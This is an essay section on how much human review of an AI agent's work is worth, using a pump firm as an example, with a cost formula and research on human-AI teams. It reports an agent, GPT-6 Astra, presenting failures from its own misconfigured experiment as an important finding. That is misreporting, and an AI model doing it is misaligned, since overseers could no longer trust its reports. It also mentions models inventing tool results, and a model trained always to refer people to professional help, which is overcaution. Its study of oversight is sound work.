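### Whether good habits carry over

A developer can't train a model on every situation in which it should ask or defer, so habits learned in some situations have to carry over to others. Askell and Carlsmith expect both good and bad habits to do so. In their example, a model is trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't help the person. This might teach the model that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and it might then act that way in other situations. This is one reason the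 constitution explains its rules instead of only stating them.

Anthropic's findings partly support this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a rather different test, where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the models' results on that test but not in separate audits.

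The same company's *Interpretability team priorities update*, published that December, was more pessimistic. In it, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow settings. Both accounts could be right if training that explains the reasons for good conduct generalizes better than training on examples of it, but still unreliably. The experiments also concerned misbehaviour in ethical dilemmas, so it is unknown whether a habit of stating assumptions or leaving decisions to their owner would generalize in the same way.

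In HumanAgencyBench, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% for asking clarifying questions, far above other models of its time, but its score dropped when the researchers added almost anything to the request, even an instruction to be a helpful assistant or a limit on length. The pump firm's agent works under several pages of instructions, which could have a similar effect, so the firm should test it with those instructions in place.

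## Deciding how much participation is worth its cost

If the pump firm adopted every question, forcing step, review and practice exercise that might help, its three people could easily spend more time on the agent's work than the agent saves them, so they have to choose. A human check is worth keeping if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the check does by taking time and spoiling good work.

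### The value of one check

Let *e* be the agent's error rate and *c* the share of its errors that the person catches. *L* is the loss from an error nobody catches, *f* is the chance that the person spoils a piece of correct work, and *H* is the harm when that happens. If the check itself costs *t*, its net value is

*e* · *c* · *L* − (1 − *e*) · *f* · *H* − *t*.

The first term is the average loss that the check prevents. The second is the average harm the check does to work that was already right, as when people made an agent's good plans worse by editing them.

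Suppose the accountant checks each price in the agent's table against the quote. Each check takes ten minutes of the accountant's time, which costs the firm €6. The accountant wrongly changes 3% of the correct prices, and each wrong change costs €100. All the firm's figures in this section are illustrative.

| Situation | *e* | *c* | *L* | Loss prevented | Harm to good work | Cost of check | Net value |
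|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | €400 | €12.00 | €2.85 | €6.00 | **+€3.15** |
| More accurate agent | 2% | 60% | €400 | €4.80 | €2.94 | €6.00 | **−€4.14** |
| More accurate agent, higher stakes | 2% | 60% | €5,000 | €60.00 | €2.94 | €6.00 | **+€51.06** |
| Less attentive accountant | 5% | 30% | €400 | €6.00 | €2.85 | €6.00 | **−€2.85** |

In the starting case, five of every 100 prices are wrong. The accountant catches three of them, which saves €1,200, but also changes some correct prices, which costs €285, and uses €600 of working time. The net gain is €315, or €3.15 per check.

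When the agent improves, the accountant has fewer errors to find, but checking takes about as long and a missed error does about as much damage. The check now loses money, even though the accountant does it as well as before. If a wrong price would cost €5,000, perhaps because the firm is signing for several years, the same check is worth about €51. A firm that dropped all its checks because the agent was now 98% accurate would also drop this one, which is worth keeping.

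In the last row, the agent is as unreliable as at the start, but the accountant catches only half as many errors. Checking still takes ten minutes and makes some correct prices wrong, so the firm would do better with no check, and better still with an effective one.

Setting the formula to zero gives the error rate at which a check breaks even:

*e* = (*f* · *H* + *t*) / (*c* · *L* + *f* · *H*).

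The break-even error rate is 3.7% when a missed error costs €400 and 0.3% when it costs €5,000. At the original error rate of 5% and a cost of €400, the accountant has to catch at least 44% of the errors for the check to pay for itself. The firm may not be able to tell whether the accountant does. If the accountant caught 12 of 20 seeded errors, the true rate could be anywhere between about 39% and 78%. A result of +€3.15 is therefore too close to zero to show whether the check is worth its cost, whereas a result of +€51 would stay positive even if the estimated catch rate were fairly inaccurate.

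*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. Review is worthwhile if the chance that an entry is correct is below 1 − *r* − *t*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that the entry is still wrong after review, *t* is the cost of review and *L* is the loss from a wrong entry. No single confidence threshold suits every entry, because losses, review costs and reviewers differ. The rule includes errors that reviewers introduce in *r*, so it assumes that they cause the same loss as errors that reviewers miss.

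#### How long to check

The formula treats a check as something a person either does or doesn't do. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who can choose how long to look. If a draft contains an error, the chance of having found it after *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. Let *R* be the cost of repairing an error, and measure *R* and *L* in minutes. Checking then pays only when the error rate is above

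*e*₀ = *κ* / (*L* − *R*),

and the best time to spend is *κ* · ln(*e*/*e*₀).

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. The threshold error rate is 0.85%. A person should spend about nine minutes checking a draft from an agent with a 5% error rate, and a little over four if the rate is 2%. In both cases, 0.85% of the drafts still go out with an error. While the agent's error rate is above the threshold, improving the agent shortens the check but doesn't reduce the errors in the finished work. Making errors quicker to find does reduce them, because it lowers the threshold. The share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85% because of the assumed search curve, and Lijo found that it drifts under other curves.

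Quicker checking doesn't always have this benefit. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In the formula, this reduces *t* and leaves *c* unchanged, which is still a gain as long as the extra confidence doesn't lead people to check less.

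### What the formula leaves out

The formula values each check separately, but regular checking also maintains people's ability to catch errors. If the accountant stops checking and their catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, the firm will find out only when it needs them for something important. The firm also uses checks to estimate the agent's error rate. If it stops checking when that rate is 2%, it won't notice if a model update raises the rate to 6%, so it should keep checking a random sample, perhaps one price in ten.

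The buyer is accountable to the director and has to explain the choice of supplier. An hour spent understanding the recommendation would help with this, but it may not correct any figures, and the formula would then count it as time spent for no benefit.

Participation can be a matter of dignity. The engineer may reasonably want a say in which seals go into a pump they designed, even if the agent would choose equally well without them. People outside the team also have a stake. A supplier that loses a long-standing contract might expect a person to have looked at the reasons.

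*Rare disasters.* *L* is an average that a firm usually estimates from errors it has already seen. Suppose one error in 500 leads to a product recall that costs €1 million. The true average loss then rises from €400 to about €2,400, and the check on the more accurate agent gains about €20 instead of losing €4. But a firm that has seen only 30 errors has a 94% chance of having seen none that led to a recall. Even a correct average is a poor guide if one such loss would close the firm. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent is fit for use, therefore allows a separate limit on risk, such as a cap on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

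But a large possible loss justifies a check only if the person can catch the error that would cause it. In the experiments on oversight displays, people using the ordinary display missed small errors that had large effects.

### Whether people improve on the agent

The standard reference on this question, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

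Where people outperformed the AI, combining the two beat either alone (by 0.46), and where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (by 0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%, below the AI. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference came from how many of its errors people corrected and how many of its right answers they changed to wrong ones. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

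Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the results, then repeat the process as new studies appear. The researchers found much the same pattern in 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

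The second figure is less certain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results measured the AI working alone, and leaving out the outlying experiments shrinks the deficit to 0.20. The encouraging half of the 2024 result has also become doubtful, because in the newer experiments combinations beat people working alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger. Combinations did do better when people and AI divided the work between them. But the researchers compared many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they treat this last finding as an idea to test.

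Neither analysis covers a team like the pump firm's very well. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person took the AI's input and then made the whole decision, usually on a task with a known answer. The results are good evidence against having someone reconsider everything a stronger agent has done, but they provide little evidence about having someone check only the delivery terms. The comparison with the AI alone also matters less where the AI isn't allowed to act alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that some work can't be fully automated for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

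#### Epoch's test on its own work

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 tasks like those its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

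GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word budget too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. The agent then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the conclusions would have found them plausible, so a reviewer would have had to check the experiment's setup to notice the mistake.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. None of the six met Epoch's staff standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

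The test didn't compare the agents' work with and without a human check. It is also weighted towards tasks agents can't yet do, because Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 usually got right first time and that Epoch now partly automates. Still, when every piece of work needs correcting, *e* is close to 1, and almost any competent review is worth doing.

### Participation against speed

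The most obvious objection to all this checking is that people use agents to save time. Lijo replies that the time people seem to save depends on when you stop measuring. Suppose two analysts each get an AI draft of a brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, is satisfied and finishes in six. The second analyst is 28 minutes faster, but somebody else will spend at least that long dealing with the wrong figures when they come to light.

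Leaving out the time people spend reviewing and redoing work can make published gains look much larger than they are. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that in the benchmark's own paper, GPT-5 made the work between 1.12 and 1.39 times faster once an expert had reviewed each result and redone the failures. Even if every result had been right, reviewing time would have limited the gain to 3.6 times. Newer models leave less to redo than GPT-5 did, but reviewing time still limits the gain as long as someone reviews everything.

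Lijo suggests dividing the time a tool saves by the number of extra errors it lets through. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. The team can then debate how long an error takes to fix, which it may know something about, rather than whether speed or care matters more.

The amount of review also depends on how well the agent identifies its doubtful answers. Chatrath and colleagues had 16 agents answer 750 audit questions about patients' records, such as whether someone had developed kidney damage after a scan. They worked out how many cases a clinician would have to review for the results to be 76% reliable. GPT-5.4 alone was right 72.8% of the time and needed review in 39.2% of cases. Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time but needed review in only 29.6% of cases. These shares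 depend on how good the researchers assumed the reviewers were. Even so, a team choosing between two agents should compare how well each one flags its doubtful answers, which may matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

### What people want, and what is good for them

People may dislike a forcing step that protects them, so a designer who follows users' stated preferences may remove a step that works. But the case for removing it is stronger than it looks, because irritation belongs in *t* and people find ways around steps they resent. For instance, they may type a full stop into a box that asks for their reasons. If everyone evades the step, it no longer catches any mistakes.

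But preferring to skip a step is poor evidence that the step is useless, because people rarely see the errors they miss. Someone who checks too little finishes early and feels efficient. In Lijo's model, a person who thinks the agent is ten times more accurate than it is spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but loses about 33 minutes once the missed errors are counted. Lijo tested part of this with AI reviewers checking briefs of nine figures each. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, a reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none otherwise. An overconfident person would have the same reason to skip the check, though this test is not evidence about people.

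Catching errors and giving people a process they like don't always conflict. Most participants in the experiment by Zhou, Roy and colleagues preferred an agent that paused at well-chosen moments. A sensible policy is to choose the less disliked of two steps that catch about as many errors, and to test before removing a step because people dislike it.

A related objection is paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. The buyer is an experienced adult who is paid to make decisions. Software that hides a recommendation until the buyer has written down their own view could seem to treat them like a schoolchild.

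One answer to the charge of paternalism is that most checks in a team protect somebody else. If the accountant doesn't check the delivery terms, the firm pays the bill and the buyer has to explain it. Requiring two people to sign a large payment isn't paternalistic towards either of them, and neither is requiring a check on an agent's figures. Another answer is that people can commit themselves to a check in advance. The three may agree on Monday to write down their views first, knowing that they will be in a hurry by Friday. The agreement carries less weight if the director pressed them into it.

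Neither answer covers a step that benefits only the person who has to take it. Suppose the firm makes an accountant work out two prices by hand purely to keep their skills fresh, and the accountant, a year from retirement, would rather not. The objection is fair in this case. If the firm depends on those skills, it can ask for the exercise as part of the job and pay for the time; otherwise, the accountant should be free to refuse. Likewise, the firm can let members switch off agent settings that protect only themselves, but not those their colleagues rely on.

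### Will people adapt?

People's trouble with agents may pass, as it largely did with search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply, among other things, that agents change faster than people can learn their weaknesses, and that better reasoning can make some failures worse, such as agents inventing tool results.

Whether people adapt well probably depends on feedback. Someone who follows a bad search result usually finds out within seconds. A team may not notice a missing delivery charge for months, and it may never learn that it rejected the better supplier. Meanwhile, it sees the agent's good work every day. People in that position will adapt partly by checking less, whether or not the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

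The two meta-analyses are weak evidence that time alone isn't enough, since the gap between combinations and the better performer persisted in the newer studies. But most participants in such experiments have little practice with the system, so we can infer little about colleagues who have used an agent for a year. While a team is still learning, it is safer to trust the agent too little than too much. In Lijo's example, overestimating the agent's accuracy tenfold loses about 33 minutes a task, compared with about seven for underestimating it tenfold.

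### Will better agents make review unnecessary?

As agents improve, many checks stop being worth the time they take. The formula implies this, because the value of a check falls as the error rate does, and Epoch's chart-making task is a real example. Agents are also taking on more whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a freelance project at least as well as a paid professional, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models do so substantially more often than their predecessors. A team that keeps every check it had two years ago is probably wasting time.

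It is hard to know when a particular check has become unnecessary. By a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies, a firm needs about 3/*e*₀ carefully audited, error-free results in a row before it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below *e*₀. At the pump firm, this means 80 error-free prices in a row where an error costs €400, and about 1,000 where it costs €5,000. Even an agent with a true error rate of 2% would have only a one-in-five chance of producing 80 in a row. The count also restarts if the developer makes a significant change to the model.

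The remaining errors may be of a different kind. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the weaknesses of the best models are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder to catch. That weakens the case for trusting the agent blindly, but also the case for human review, since a reviewer who can't see the remaining errors adds nothing.

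Forecasts don't settle the matter either. MIT researchers estimate that by 2029 most models will manage 80% to 95% of text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard (Fortune, 2026). They add that automation may be further off where people can tolerate few errors. The estimate dates from April 2026, and models have improved a good deal since.

Mitchell and colleagues make the more basic point that an agent can't be perfect for people who want conflicting things. The engineer wants the longest-lasting seal and the accountant wants the cheapest, and making the agent more accurate won't settle which of them should give way.

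#### Answering for a decision

Another reason review will remain necessary is that someone has to answer for the decision, and a person can't properly answer for what they don't understand. If the director asks why the firm left a supplier it had used for ten years, "the agent recommended it, and it is usually right" may be true, but it gives the director nothing to question or correct. According to Fortune, Deloitte delivered reports to government clients in Australia and Canada that turned out to be full of fabrications. The reports carried Deloitte's name, so Deloitte had to answer for them however the text was produced.

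People often answer for things they don't fully understand, which is a good reason not to demand that they follow every step of an agent's work. Directors sign accounts they couldn't have prepared, and buyers accept a laboratory's certificate without knowing how the test works. But directors and buyers can question a specialist, who also answers for the work and can lose a licence or a client over it. An agent can explain its work too, but nobody can hold it to account in this way.

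The buyer needs to know what the firm was choosing between, why B beat A, which assumption would reverse the result, and who checked it, but doesn't need to recalculate twelve yearly costs. A fair test is whether the buyer could explain this to the director for two minutes without opening the agent's report. Gaining this understanding takes about the same effort however accurate the agent becomes, and the team should set aside time for it separately from the checks for errors.

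### Participation for show

Some participation can't affect the result. A person who approves everything catches no errors and spoils no good work, so the check is worth −*t* by the formula, or −€6 per check at the pump firm. The true value is lower, because colleagues who see a name beside the check may take less care. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an overseer in this position becomes "a superficial actor in a system they cannot meaningfully penetrate".

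*Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that comes close to isolating how much empty participation hurts an agent's performance. An agent carried out ten research tasks, from the first idea to the written report. One version had to ask the user before every action, but no user was there, and each question received an automatic instruction to continue. That version asked 92 questions and scored 0.24, while a version that couldn't ask questions scored 0.39. Ten tasks with one small model are weak evidence, but the result is a reason not to count an agent's questions as a sign of human involvement.

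The same paper also describes the opposite kind of participation. A complexity theorist used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem over eight rounds of instructions. The model drafted the proofs and the text, and the theorist noticed that earlier work was missing and that one step relied on a false assumption. It is clear what the theorist changed, though this is a single success story and other models have since surpassed Gemini 3 Pro.

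People can also make a sincere effort to supervise an agent and achieve nothing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would have revealed a fault. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes keeping review for points where human judgement materially affects the outcome's safety or usefulness, and letting routine work proceed within agreed limits.

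To apply this, the pump firm can ask three questions about each point where a person takes part. Does the person see anything that could change their mind? Can they still say no? Has anyone ever changed anything there? The answer to the last question can mislead, because a check against a rare disaster may go years without finding one. Only seeded errors or a drill will show whether such a check works.

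| Participation | Could it change the outcome? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant compares a price with the linked page of the quote | Yes | Check every price while more than about 4% are wrong, then a sample |
| The buyer approves each standard reminder | Hardly, since the wording is fixed | Drop it |
| The engineer "confirms" the ranking an hour before the contract is signed | No, it comes too late | Ask for the engineer's view before the agent recommends anything |
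| The buyer compares an order with the firm's own records before sending it | Yes, and the firm can't undo a mistake | Keep it, however accurate the agent becomes |
| The director countersigns without seeing the reasons | No | Give the director half a page of reasons and the power to refuse, or remove the signature |

When the firm drops a check, it should also take the person's name off the list of commitments. Otherwise the others will assume that somebody is still doing it.
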